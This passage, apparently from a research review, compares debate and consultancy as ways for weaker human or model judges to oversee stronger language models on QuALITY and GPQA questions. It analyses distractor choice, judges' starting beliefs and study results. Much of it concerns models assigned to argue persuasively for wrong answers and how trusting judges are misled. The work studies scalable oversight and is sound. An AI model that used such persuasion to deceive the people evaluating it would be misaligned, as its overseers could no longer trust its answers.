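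Reducing the list to two options for a debate should make this worse. With one distractor instead of three, a solver's mistake is less likely to lead to a listed answer, and a solver who works by elimination has only one option to rule out. A more direct way to test GPQA's distractors would be to replace one wrong option at a time and measure accuracy before and after. The changes by Recchia and colleagues could be used in such a test, but they were made to obtain better arguments rather than to compare accuracy.

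### Comparison with QuALITY

A dishonest debater inherits rather different material from the two datasets.

| | QuALITY | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the wrong option | Freelance writers who have read the story | Experts in the subject |
| Who is meant to be fooled | Readers with 45 seconds of access to the text | Non-experts with web access and plenty of time |
| What could refute it | A passage in the story, which the debater can quote and a program can verify | A calculation, a scientific principle or a published fact, which the judge may be unable to check |
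| Is there a record of the most tempting wrong option? | Yes, from careful readers' votes and hurried readers' choices, though with few people per question | The accounts of GPQA describe no vote of this kind |

The difference in what could refute a wrong option depends partly on the experiment. In one version of GPQA, Kenton and colleagues gave debaters an article that the honest side could quote, but that didn't make the wrong option easier to defend.

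Without a record of which distractor tempts people most, an experimenter who wants the best distractor for a GPQA question has to collect that data. Asking new non-experts would be slow, at half an hour or more per person per question. Counting language models' wrong answers would be much faster, and the answers Land and Bikel collected show that it is feasible. But the distractors that models choose most often may not be the ones that most tempt a human judge.

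## What judges believe before they read any argument

A distractor can look right as soon as a judge reads the options, or only after someone presents evidence for it. Experimenters can tell these cases apart by measuring judges' beliefs before the arguments start. On QuALITY, most judges start close to even odds when the story is hidden.

### Naive answers and stated probabilities

In the naive baseline of the study by Khan and colleagues, judges saw neither the story nor any arguments. The language-model judge answered 48% of questions correctly and human judges answered 60% correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

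The model's 48% comes from only 47 questions, so its margin of error is about 14 points either way and it can't be distinguished from guessing. The baseline also tests whether the judge remembers the stories. QuALITY's stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 probably saw them in training. A judge that remembered them well enough to answer would have scored much higher than 48%. This result applies only to the models that Khan and colleagues used, so a later model would need its own baseline.

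For the human baseline, Khan and colleagues needed fresh questions, because people who have already judged a debate about a story know something about it. They collected 480 judgements on 24 questions, or 20 per question. If all the judgements were independent, the standard error would be about 2 points. If the judges always agreed with each other, it would be 10 points, since there would really be only 24 results. A standard error of 5 points would put the true figure anywhere between 50% and 70%. (The calculations in this section are illustrative and do not come from the studies, except where the text says so.)

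These judges also had to take a side, because the interface accepted probabilities in steps of five points but not 50%. A judge with no opinion still had to lean 55% to 45%. An option's position on the screen swayed human judges more in the naive condition than when they had a transcript, as one would expect if they were partly guessing.

Michael and colleagues found that the judge's starting belief was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%. They scored only the final probability, so some judges may have entered 50% at the start without much thought.

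The 60% from Khan and colleagues is how often judges leaned toward the correct answer, while the range from Michael and colleagues is how far judges leaned in either direction. A judge who gives the correct answer a 52% probability on every question has almost no opinion, but would score 100% if forced to choose.

The averages that Michael and colleagues report also give a rough idea of which way judges leaned at the start. In human debates, judges finished with an average score of −0.89 after an average of 2.7 rounds. Each round carried a penalty of 0.05 and added about 0.09 bits of information. Adding back the penalties and subtracting the information gained gives a starting score of about −1.0, the score for saying 50% every time. If judges had started every debate with 55% on the correct answer, the starting score would have been −0.86. They therefore seem to have had no consistent lean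 towards the correct answer.

### What the options give away

A model trained to answer without the text can do better than these judges. The best question-only model that Pang and colleagues tested in 2021 scored 43.3% on all of QuALITY and 38.2% on QuALITY-HARD, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. They trained it on about 88,000 questions from RACE, a collection of school reading tests, and then on QuALITY itself. The same model scored 55.4% on the full dataset when it also saw extracts from the text, so it achieved about 60% of that advantage over guessing without them. Pang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been using the text effectively.

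They also minimized the overlap between the question writers in the training and test sets, so the model can't have gained much by learning one writer's habits. The cues it found were probably more general.

The head start that a judge gets from the options in a debate depends on which distractor the experimenter keeps. Suppose that a model chooses between two options in the same proportions as it would choose them from the full list of four. If the three distractors are equally attractive, a score of 38.2% on four options becomes 65% on two. If one distractor attracts 35% of the model's choices and the experimenter keeps it, the score becomes 52%. Keeping the most attractive distractor could therefore remove most of the head start.

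The HARD label probably also removes some of the judges' initial lean towards the correct answer. When the options gave the answer away, most of the timed annotators could get it right, so the question would not qualify as HARD. Questions whose options made a distractor look right were more likely to stay in. The even starting beliefs in debate experiments may therefore partly result from how the questions were chosen, and a random set of reading questions might produce a stronger lean towards the truth.

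### Why a tempting option can leave a judge undecided

Judges have no strong opinion about the tempting wrong options in QuALITY because they haven't read the story. The hurried and careful readers who identified those options had access to it, so they could recognise a scene that a distractor resembled. For example, the distractor about Si Pond's behaviour at a banquet is tempting to somebody who remembers the banquet, which the judge has never read about.

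Fiction also makes general knowledge less useful. One question from the easier half of QuALITY is about the greatest fear of a character called Russell. The options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone (the correct answer), and living forever. A judge's view about which of these fears is most common is weak evidence about Russell's.

A judge's starting belief also depends on how plausible the two options look relative to each other. If they look about equally plausible, the judge should start near 50%, however tempting the distractor is. A judge starts out confident in the wrong answer only if it looks much better than the correct one, while an absurd distractor makes the judge confident in the correct answer. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study also knew how the writers had produced the questions, so they had reason to discount an option that merely sounded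 right.

On QuALITY, then, a good distractor probably misleads the judge mostly after the debate starts. For example, Pashkov's remark about disturbances could not sway the judge until the dishonest debater quoted it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly treats hidden-passage QuALITY as a case where the judge lacks decisive evidence and debate can help by revealing it.

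The experiment by Parrish and colleagues suggested the opposite, but their judges could skim the passage and may have found the same misleading scenes that QuALITY's annotators did.

### Performance gap recovered

Raw accuracy doesn't show how much of a judge's success comes from the procedure. To account for the starting point, Khan and colleagues use a measure called performance gap recovered:

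performance gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − naive accuracy) ÷ (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

Debate and consultancy can be scored by how much of the gap between naive and expert accuracy they close. The naive judge sees neither the text nor any arguments, while the expert judge can read the whole text. A score of 0% means the protocol does no better than the naive baseline, and 100% means it does as well as giving the judge the text. With language-model judges, naive accuracy was 48%, debate accuracy 75.6% and expert accuracy 92.5%, so debate closed 27.6 of the 44.5 points, or 62%. Khan and colleagues report about 60% on a larger set of 400 questions.

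If the naive score had been 60%, the same debate accuracy would have recovered only 48% of the gap. Consultancy would have been affected more. Its accuracy of 54% recovers 13% of the gap from a naive score of 48%, but from 60% the figure would be −18%, because judges would have done better without the consultant. Changing the distractor could move the naive score by those 12 points.

The share of the gap that debate recovers also depends on the accuracy used as the ceiling. Khan and colleagues had no human expert baseline, so they used the 89% that annotators with the text had scored on QuALITY-HARD, though they expected the true figure to be higher for their stricter selection of questions. Human judges scored 88% with debate, compared with a naive baseline of 60%. This recovers 97% of the gap if the ceiling is 89%, but 70% if it is 100%.

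The "performance gap recovered" metric adjusts for distractors that look right before judges read any argument, but not for distractors that are easy to defend. Two experiments could have the same naive and expert accuracy, yet debate could recover less of the gap in one because its dishonest debaters had better quotations to use.

### A simple model of plausibility

A small model can separate these two effects. It is an invented illustration, and nobody has fitted it to the experiments. Suppose that a judge adds up everything on a single scale, where positive numbers favour the correct answer:

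- b is the judge's starting lean towards the correct answer,
- h is how far the honest side's arguments push the judge towards it, and
- d is how far the dishonest side's arguments push the judge away from it.

The judge also adds random noise from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and chooses the correct answer if the total is above zero. If Φ(x) is the share of that distribution below x, then:

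naive accuracy = Φ(b)

debate accuracy = Φ(b + h − d)

consultancy accuracy = ½ × [Φ(b + h) + Φ(b − d)]

The last formula averages over the honest and dishonest consultants. For scale, naive scores of 48% and 60% correspond to b = −0.05 and b = 0.25. In the table, h stays at 1.5 and the distractor becomes less plausible from top to bottom. Debate's advantage is in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

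| Distractor | b | d | Naive | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As easy to defend as the truth | 0 | 1.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Harder to defend | 0 | 1 | 50% | 69% | 55% | 15 |
| Weak, and slightly implausible at first sight | 0.4 | 0.3 | 66% | 95% | 76% | 19 |
| Plainly wrong | 2 | 0 | 98% | about 100% | 99% | 1 |

Debate's advantage is largest when the wrong answer is moderately plausible. If the wrong answer is as easy to defend as the right one, the debaters' arguments are about equally persuasive, and the judge can do little better than guess. The judge hardly needs either procedure to reject an answer that is plainly wrong.

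However, the bottom row changes both b and d, and nearly all of the drop comes from b. If the judge starts at even odds and only d falls, debate's advantage rises to about 23 points at d = 0.3 and is still 22 at d = 0, where debate accuracy is 93% and consultancy accuracy is 72%. Judges on QuALITY start near even odds, so the model predicts that replacing the best distractor with a weaker one would usually widen debate's lead over consultancy, as long as judges couldn't tell that the weaker option was wrong before reading the arguments.

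Debate's advantage shrinks when the dishonest debater concedes, as language models sometimes do. Conceding pushes the judge towards the truth, which makes d negative. At d = −1, with b still at 0, debate accuracy is 99% and consultancy accuracy is 89%, so the advantage falls to 11 points.

### Where the model could fail

The model's judge is too trusting. If the judge starts at even odds (b = 0) and the dishonest consultant is at all persuasive, the judge must believe the consultant more than half the time. But human judges in the study by Michael and colleagues, who also started near even odds, rejected dishonest human consultants 60% of the time. They knew the consultant might be lying, and they could ask questions and treat evasive answers as a bad sign.

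Subtracting a fixed amount from every consultant's persuasive force adds this suspicion to the model. The best amount is halfway between h and d, which makes the judge equally accurate with honest and dishonest consultants. In the second row of the table, consultancy accuracy then rises from 55% to 60%, and debate's advantage falls to 9 points. In the third row, consultancy accuracy rises from 76% to 84%, and debate's advantage falls to 10 points, about half what it was. Debate still helps most against distractors of intermediate plausibility.

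The model also assumes that an argument is equally strong in debate and consultancy. In a real debate, the opponent can expose a misleading quotation, which lowers d, while a consultant has twice as much space as a debater. Two speakers may also add more noise than one, and if the noise in debate had twice the variance, debate accuracy in the second row would fall from 69% to 64%. The value of h may not stay at 1.5 when the distractor changes, because a distractor that fits the same scenes as the correct answer makes the honest debater's evidence less decisive.

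Another assumption is that half of the consultants are dishonest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* considers open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer, a cleaner baseline because it doesn't force the consultant to argue for a false answer. If the consultant chose correctly 90% of the time, consultancy accuracy in the second row would be 86%, well above debate's 69%. A more plausible distractor would then affect accuracy mostly by misleading the consultant.

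Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that starting beliefs and arguments simply add up. People tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, so an argument may have less force when the judge already disagrees with it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe a judge with neutral starting beliefs as the ideal case for debate, but think real evaluators are unlikely to start with no beliefs about the answer. In one of their experiments, people who knew that a model was usually right became more confident in its answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

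*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar problem in consultancies about COVID-19. Consultants who agreed with a judge's initial belief often strengthened it, whether or not it was correct, and those who disagreed often met resistance. How much an argument moved a judge therefore depended on the judge's initial belief, b, which the model does not allow. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in this experiment.

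Experiments on QuALITY can't show how much judges' prior beliefs matter, because so few of the judges start with a strong belief. Michael and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) deliberately included people with mistaken beliefs. They wrote pairs of statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, so that a general misconception would make the false statement more believable. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research.

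Human judges chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. On the model's scale, they moved from −0.22 to 0.19, so the honest debaters were more persuasive than the dishonest ones by about 0.4. Consultancy produced no improvement. Judges who started with less confidence gained more from debate. This is consistent with strong beliefs resisting argument, but it doesn't show on its own that confident judges gave the arguments less weight. The additive model also predicts smaller gains for judges who are confidently wrong, because the same push is less likely to move them past zero.

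## Debate and consultancy results on QuALITY

Judges on QuALITY usually start near even odds, so their final accuracy depends mostly on what they read during the session. In the earliest experiments, in 2022, judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, and written arguments did not help them. Starting in 2023, researchers hid the story from judges, and debate usually led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy.

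These experiments used language models from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable. Results that depend on how well a model argues may therefore no longer hold, though results with human debaters should be less affected.

### Judges who could skim the story

For their single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read QuALITY texts, mostly science fiction stories, and argue for assigned options. The published set has 2,944 arguments on 112 texts, with half of the arguments defending correct answers. When a pilot judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend convincingly. In the main experiment, 194 crowd workers served as judges, with three per question in each condition.

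Parrish and colleagues split their results by how each distractor had qualified, as the earlier table shows. Since about half had met both criteria, overall accuracy must have been 65% to 69% for judges who saw only the passage, about 73% for those who also saw extracts, and 70% or 71% for those who saw extracts and arguments. The extracts therefore added about 5 to 8 points, and the arguments took 2 or 3 points away again. (This estimate and the margins of error below are simple calculations that do not come from the studies. The margins treat every session as independent.)

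Judges may have barely read the arguments. The median judge took 57 seconds with extracts and arguments, only 3 seconds longer than with extracts alone, although most people would need more than half a minute to read two arguments of up to 500 characters each. In a survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, some after finding them too misleading. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

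How writers presented an option still seems to have affected how often judges chose it. Judges chose an option about 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten additional words in its argument, and 4.2 points more often for every additional extract. A distractor that resembles several scenes in a story gives its defender more to extract, and going from one extract to three would add about 8 points at that rate. The real effect could be smaller, since writers may have found more extracts for options that were already more believable.

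Neither side could reply to the other in this experiment. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a round of counter-arguments to test whether this was why the arguments hadn't helped. Judges again performed about as well without the arguments as with them.

### Judges who could not see the story

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions with human judges between February and August 2023. People debated in 154 sessions and acted as consultants in 96, while GPT-4 played both debaters in 87 and the consultant in 76.

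Khan and colleagues used language models for every debater and consultant. The strongest, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy that couldn't see the story picked the version it rated most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds. In the main test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Language models judged the same questions.

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to debate, as they describe in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from the two earlier studies. Their test used 433 questions from QuALITY-HARD, with two rounds per debate.

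All three teams used the best distractor, and their main results were as follows.

| Study | Debaters and consultants | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% |
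| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | 77% | 68% |

Human judges were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when people argued and when GPT-4-Turbo did. The exact match is partly luck. Michael and colleagues, who studied human debaters and consultants, found a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The difference remained barely significant (p = 0.049) when they allowed for the different mix of judges in each condition. They also introduced consultancy in June, after months of debates, so their judges had less practice with it.

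The evidence from Khan and colleagues is stronger. Human judges who read finished transcripts were more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.001), but each of the 47 questions received many verdicts, so the verdicts are not fully independent. Khan and colleagues had also run several smaller trials with other questions, prompts and models. Across these trials and the main test, accuracy in debates with finished transcripts ranged from 86% to 92%, and debate beat consultancy in every comparison.

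Accuracy also understates how badly some consultancies went. Judges of human consultants averaged −1.24 under the logarithmic scoring rule, worse than the −1 they would have scored by giving each answer 50% and stopping at once. A judge can be right three times in four and still score this badly by being very confident in the wrong answer the rest of the time.

### Why arguments helped in one set of experiments and not the other

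Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their result was better than that of the 2022 experiments. Their debates could always continue for another round, so a debater who lied had to expect a challenge. Judges could ask questions. They also had to rely on the debaters, whereas a judge who can skim the story may learn as much from skimming as from the arguments.

The later experiments suggest that the third reason matters most. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three and found the same accuracy whether human judges could question the debaters or only read the finished transcript. Arnesen and colleagues found that their model judge was just as accurate after one round as after two. So neither questions nor unlimited rounds are essential, at least for the kinds of judge in those tests.

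The two teams also made different comparisons: Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help judges more than extracts alone, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposing advocates help more than one. Debate could beat consultancy even if its arguments added nothing to its quotations, because the second debater brings quotations for the other answer. Differences in the distractors are a less likely explanation for the differing results, since both teams chose options that QuALITY's annotators had marked as tempting.

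### The same kind of distractor with different advocates

GPT-4's results in the study by Michael and colleagues show that a tempting distractor misleads judges less often when the consultant arguing for it is less skilled. Judges were right in 60% of sessions with a dishonest human consultant and 87% of sessions with GPT-4 as the dishonest consultant. The researchers selected the distractors by the same rule in both cases. If about half of the consultants were dishonest, the 27-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

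Judges were also more accurate with dishonest AI consultants than with honest ones, at 87% against 74%. The 13-point gap has a similar margin of error and could easily be chance. Michael and colleagues offer a plausible explanation if the gap is real. A judge who catches the model in a clumsy lie, or gets it to make a good case for the other answer, learns that it is probably defending the wrong answer. An honest consultant gives no signal as clear as that, and the judge may keep doubting it.

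GPT-4's main weakness was its use of the story. In each round of consultancy, it quoted an average of 169 new characters out of a possible 500, compared with 402 for human consultants. About a quarter of the text it quoted was repeated, compared with 2% for people. A distractor like the one about Pashkov and the Americans depends on a few sentences that seem to support it, so an advocate who doesn't find them gains little from the distractor's design.

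Human consultants also learned to handle judges who knew how distractors are written. In feedback sessions, participants noted that a dishonest consultant could deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer. But this could make a judge suspicious, since a question writer was unlikely to offer an answer that nothing in the story suggested. Appearing cooperative and offering some evidence sometimes worked better. Judges learned to describe the version of events in which the other answer would be true and ask the consultant to disprove it.

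The skill of the debaters also affected judges' accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right in 78% of debates between two copies of GPT-4 and 84% of debates between humans, but the difference was not statistically significant. Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 in a trial with 519 human verdicts. These weaker models were less persuasive as consultants, and judges were also less accurate when the models debated. A weak dishonest debater makes the distractor easier to reject, but the honest debater was equally weak and may have failed to show why the distractor was wrong.

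When GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments for the wrong answer and 16 for the correct one, the arguments for the wrong answer varied more in persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues infer that there are many poor ways to defend a wrong answer and that picking the best of 16 arguments removes the poor ones. An experiment that used the first argument the model wrote would therefore make the same wrong answers look weaker.

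### When advocates become more persuasive

To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament with 20 debaters, made from four language models with different ways of improving their arguments. Each pair debated 291 questions twice, swapping answers the second time. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which only the difference between two ratings matters:

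probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Each debater also received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters did better with correct answers, and the difference was larger for those that were more persuasive overall. When two copies of the same model debated, more persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts. The judge was right 75.6% of the time with the strongest debaters, which corresponds to an advantage of about 196 Elo points for the correct answer.

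Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that telling the truth is easier than lying in QuALITY debates. But the size of the advantage must depend partly on how well the story supports the wrong answer. The advantage would grow if the wrong answer had no support, and disappear if it had as much support as the correct one. Their strict question filter also favoured the honest side.

By contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made these models argue well for correct answers and poorly for wrong ones. Selecting the most persuasive arguments therefore improved the honest consultants less than the dishonest ones, who had no opponent to expose them.

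Part of the decline follows from how researchers calculate consultancy accuracy. If the judge sees equally many honest and dishonest consultants, the formula becomes:

consultancy accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of honest consultants believed − share of dishonest consultants believed)

According to Arnesen and colleagues, the GPT-4-Turbo judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge who agrees with 90% of consultants can be at most 60% accurate, even if every consultant the judge rejects is dishonest. If the figure was exactly 90%, an accuracy of 54% means that the judge agreed with 94% of honest consultants and 86% of dishonest ones.

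A judge this trusting would accept most distractors from almost any fluent consultant, so the 54% is weak evidence of how plausible the distractors were. The judge's trust also inflates debate's lead over consultancy, which was 22 points with this judge and 10 with human judges. The human judges also had trouble with dishonest consultants but were much less willing to believe everyone.

Arnesen and colleagues dealt with this problem by fine-tuning the judge, which had agreed with consultants 72% of the time before the consultants were trained to persuade it. They then trained the debaters through self-play, in which two copies of the model debated each other and learned to prefer the arguments that made the judge more confident in their side. This training didn't use the correct answers. As the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%, the judge's accuracy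 in debates between identical copies rose by 4 points (p < 0.000001).

Both copies improved in these debates, so the dishonest side became better at defending the best distractor while the judge became more accurate. Training consultants raised the share of consultants the judge agreed with from 36% to 50% and had no clear effect on accuracy. The limit described above cannot explain this result, because a judge that agrees with half of all consultants could in principle be right every time. The decline that Khan and colleagues found may therefore have depended on their judge's tendency to agree with consultants, while the lack of improvement seems more general.

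Training also changed how the models quoted the story. Debaters quoted 96% more words from it than at the start of training. Consultants quoted 70% less, though this varied so much that the trend was barely significant, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. A consultant who can persuade the judge without evidence doesn't need a distractor that fits the story. Debaters gained from having evidence, so how much the story supports the distractor should matter more in debate than in consultancy.

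In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic reported on an earlier attempt, in which training models to debate QuALITY questions in a single round did not significantly increase the judge's accuracy. The improvement that Arnesen and colleagues found was small, came from one 8-billion-parameter model, and may not continue with stronger models.

### Quotations, arguments and replies

Khan and colleagues tested how much a dishonest advocate depends on free-form argument. They ran three versions of debate and consultancy with GPT-4-Turbo, in which advocates could use only quotations from the story, only their own arguments, or both. This is the closest experiment in this section to a controlled test of how advocates defend a distractor, because the questions and options stayed the same and only the material advocates could use changed.

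In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Dishonest advocates could make things up more easily without quotations, and the side defending the correct answer had a strong advantage when the judge saw only quotations. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy, which suggests that the distractors had less direct support in the text and that their advocates compensated with their own words.

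Parrish and colleagues found the same order with human judges, who were more accurate with extracts alone than with extracts and arguments. This is modest support, because their judges could also see the passage and the difference was only 2 or 3 points. Of the 16 human judges who gave Khan and colleagues feedback, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

A distractor can be tempting in two ways. If sentences in the story seem to confirm it, a dishonest debater can defend it by quotation alone. If it fits only an unusual reading of the events, the debater has to persuade the judge to accept that reading. The second kind should lose more of its appeal in the version with quotations only. Khan and colleagues did not sort their distractors this way, but the test could be repeated with QuALITY questions sorted beforehand.

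To study the role of replies, Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger forms of consultancy. In the ensembled form, the judge assesses a separate consultancy for each answer, and the researchers average the two verdicts. In the double form, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. Accuracy increased with each step towards debate.

| Procedure | What the judge has | Accuracy |
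|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| Debate | A case for each answer, with replies | 77% |

Only 2 points of the 9-point gap between single consultancy and debate came from letting the debaters see and answer each other's speeches. Most of debate's benefit came from the judge hearing a case for both answers. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that the debaters either did not meaningfully refute each other or did so without affecting the judge.

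One of their transcripts, about why a family is travelling together, shows how this can happen. One debater says the family are missionaries who want to colonise planets, and quotes a relative's plan to have many children. The other says the family want to make money, and quotes the grandfather's boast about a fortune he once made. Neither quotation gives the reason for the trip. In the second round, each debater accuses the other of misreading a quotation, and the judge has much the same evidence as before.

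These results come from a small model arguing before another model, and replies may help human judges more. In the debate about "The Cool War", for example, the human judge misread the honest debater's evidence and changed sides after an objection. But Khan and colleagues also found that their best model judge was most accurate after one or two rounds and did not improve in longer debates.

Averaging two consultancies also makes accuracy depend on the distractor in almost the same way as debate does. In the additive model from the previous section, the judge gives the correct answer more than 50% on average when the honest consultant's push towards it exceeds the dishonest consultant's push away from it, assuming the judge starts at even odds. Each consultancy adds its own noise, so:

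ensembled accuracy = Φ((h − d) ÷ √2)

With h = 1.5 and d = 1, the model gives 55% for single consultancy, 64% for ensembled consultancy and 69% for debate, the same order as in the experiment. A weaker distractor would help both ensembled consultancy and debate, so the difference between those two should be less sensitive to the choice of distractor than the difference between debate and single consultancy.

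### Whether some distractors mislead more than others

If some best distractors were much more misleading than others, judges would tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Michael and colleagues checked for this in the questions they had used in more than one session. Human debate outcomes varied as much within a question (a variance of 0.15) as across all debates (0.13), so they found no clear evidence that the question determined the result. They had only about 1.5 debates per question on average, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

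Khan and colleagues had more verdicts per question. When they pooled the verdicts of several human judges on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, debate accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. At 98%, the pooled verdict would be wrong on about one of the 47 questions. Very few of these distractors can therefore have misled most of their judges in debate. Typically, when one judge chose the wrong answer, other judges of the same question did not, although some of them had seen different arguments.

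In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy varied much more from question to question with dishonest consultants than with honest ones. That would be expected if some distractors were much easier for a lone consultant to defend than others. But part of the difference is statistical, because accuracy measured from a few verdicts varies more by chance when judges are right about 60% of the time than when they are right 90% of the time. Accuracy would also vary more if judges could draw out the evidence for the correct answer more easily on some questions than on others.

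None of these experiments replaced the distractor while keeping the question the same. Parrish and colleagues came closest by comparing distractors that had qualified in different ways, but those distractors belonged to different questions, which may have differed in difficulty for other reasons. The experiments show that debate can beat consultancy when the distractor is tempting, but they don't show how much the gap would change with one of the two distractors that the researchers dropped.

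Comparing studies does not settle whether debate's lead depends on using the best distractor. Kenton and colleagues generally used a random distractor, and Arnesen and colleagues describe their results on reading comprehension as similar to those of Khan and colleagues. This suggests that the lead does not depend on the best distractor, but the studies also differed in their models, prompts and judges. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, from 2025, used yet another rule for choosing the distractor, so its results do not settle the question either.

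A direct test would need many more human sessions than any of these teams collected. An 80% chance of detecting an increase in debate accuracy from 84% to 89% would require about 730 debates with each type of distractor, nearly five times as many as Michael and colleagues ran with human debaters. Detecting a five-point change in the gap between debate and consultancy would take roughly 1,900 sessions in each of four groups. Using the same questions with both distractors would reduce these numbers somewhat. Language-model judges would make the sessions much cheaper, but the test would work only if the judge did not simply believe whatever a consultant said.

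## Debate and consultancy results on GPQA

On GPQA, the judge reads the same question as the debaters and lacks only the expertise to answer it. Debate has been less useful here than on QuALITY. Judges still do better after a debate than after a consultancy, but often not much better than they do alone.

On GPQA, a debater can cite a formula or a well-known result instead of verified quotations from a story, but the judge has to know whether it is correct and applies to the question.

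### A question with a common slip

An invented question, easier than those in GPQA, shows the difference. A healthy woman has a brother with a recessive disease, which develops only in people with two faulty copies of a gene. Her parents are healthy. Her partner is healthy but carries one faulty copy. What is the probability that their first child will have the disease? The options are 1/6, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2.

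Both of the woman's parents must be carriers, since each passed a faulty copy to her brother. Their child is equally likely to inherit two faulty copies, one from the mother only, one from the father only, or none. The woman is healthy, so she can't have two. That leaves three possibilities, and she is a carrier in two of them. Two carriers have an affected child a quarter of the time, so the answer is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. The common mistake is to forget that her health rules out one possibility, which makes her chance of being a carrier 1/2 and the answer 1/8.

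The dishonest debater, who defends 1/8, can correctly say that half of the children of two carriers are carriers themselves. If the honest debater objects that the woman is known to be healthy, the dishonest debater can reply that her health cannot change the genes she inherited. This is also true, but her health is still evidence about which genes she inherited. A program that checked quotations against a textbook would find nothing wrong with the dishonest debater's case.

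The judge can check the multiplication and list the four possibilities. Seeing why one of them must be excluded requires some understanding of probability, but the honest debater can reduce this step to counting. Of 400 children born to such parents, about 100 would be ill, 200 would be healthy carriers and 100 would be healthy non-carriers, so 200 of the 300 healthy children are carriers. If the disputed step were the choice of an approximation in quantum mechanics, the honest debater might not find such a simple explanation, and the judge might have to side with whoever sounded more competent.

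In a consultancy, a dishonest consultant would have no reason to bring up the woman's health. The judge would see a true rule followed by a correct multiplication.

The choice of distractor matters here too. If the dishonest debater had to defend 1/2, the honest debater could point out that even two certain carriers have an affected child only a quarter of the time. But 1/8 can mislead the judge before the debate starts, because a judge who tries the calculation may make the same mistake. Judges on QuALITY can't make a comparable mistake about a story they haven't read. An unaided GPQA judge could therefore score well below 50% against a tempting distractor, or well above 50% with some knowledge of genetics, so debate accuracy means little without the naive baseline.

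### Results with a random wrong option

Kenton and colleagues included GPQA among five "closed" tasks, in which the judge and the debaters have the same information. The others covered exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic and common misconceptions. They sampled 128 questions per task, drawing on the whole of GPQA rather than the Diamond subset, and paired each correct answer with a random wrong option. (The calculations of chance and margins of error in this section do not come from the studies.)

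Gemini 1.5 Pro, then Google's strongest model, played every debater and consultant. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per speech, and both debaters spoke at the same time. For each speech, the model wrote four versions and picked the most persuasive. In consultancy, the judge could question the consultant between rounds.

Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy on GPQA and the other closed tasks. Kenton and colleagues show GPQA accuracies only in a chart, and they tested for significance on the five closed tasks together. The comparisons between debate and the unaided judge therefore apply to the five tasks as a group.

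| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with the judge alone (five closed tasks) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative, because they think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap. The judges in the two middle rows gained little or nothing from debate. Even the gain for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence, because one of several comparisons can easily reach p = 0.037 by chance. GPQA's separate results could not settle the question either, since an accuracy of 60% on 128 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points.

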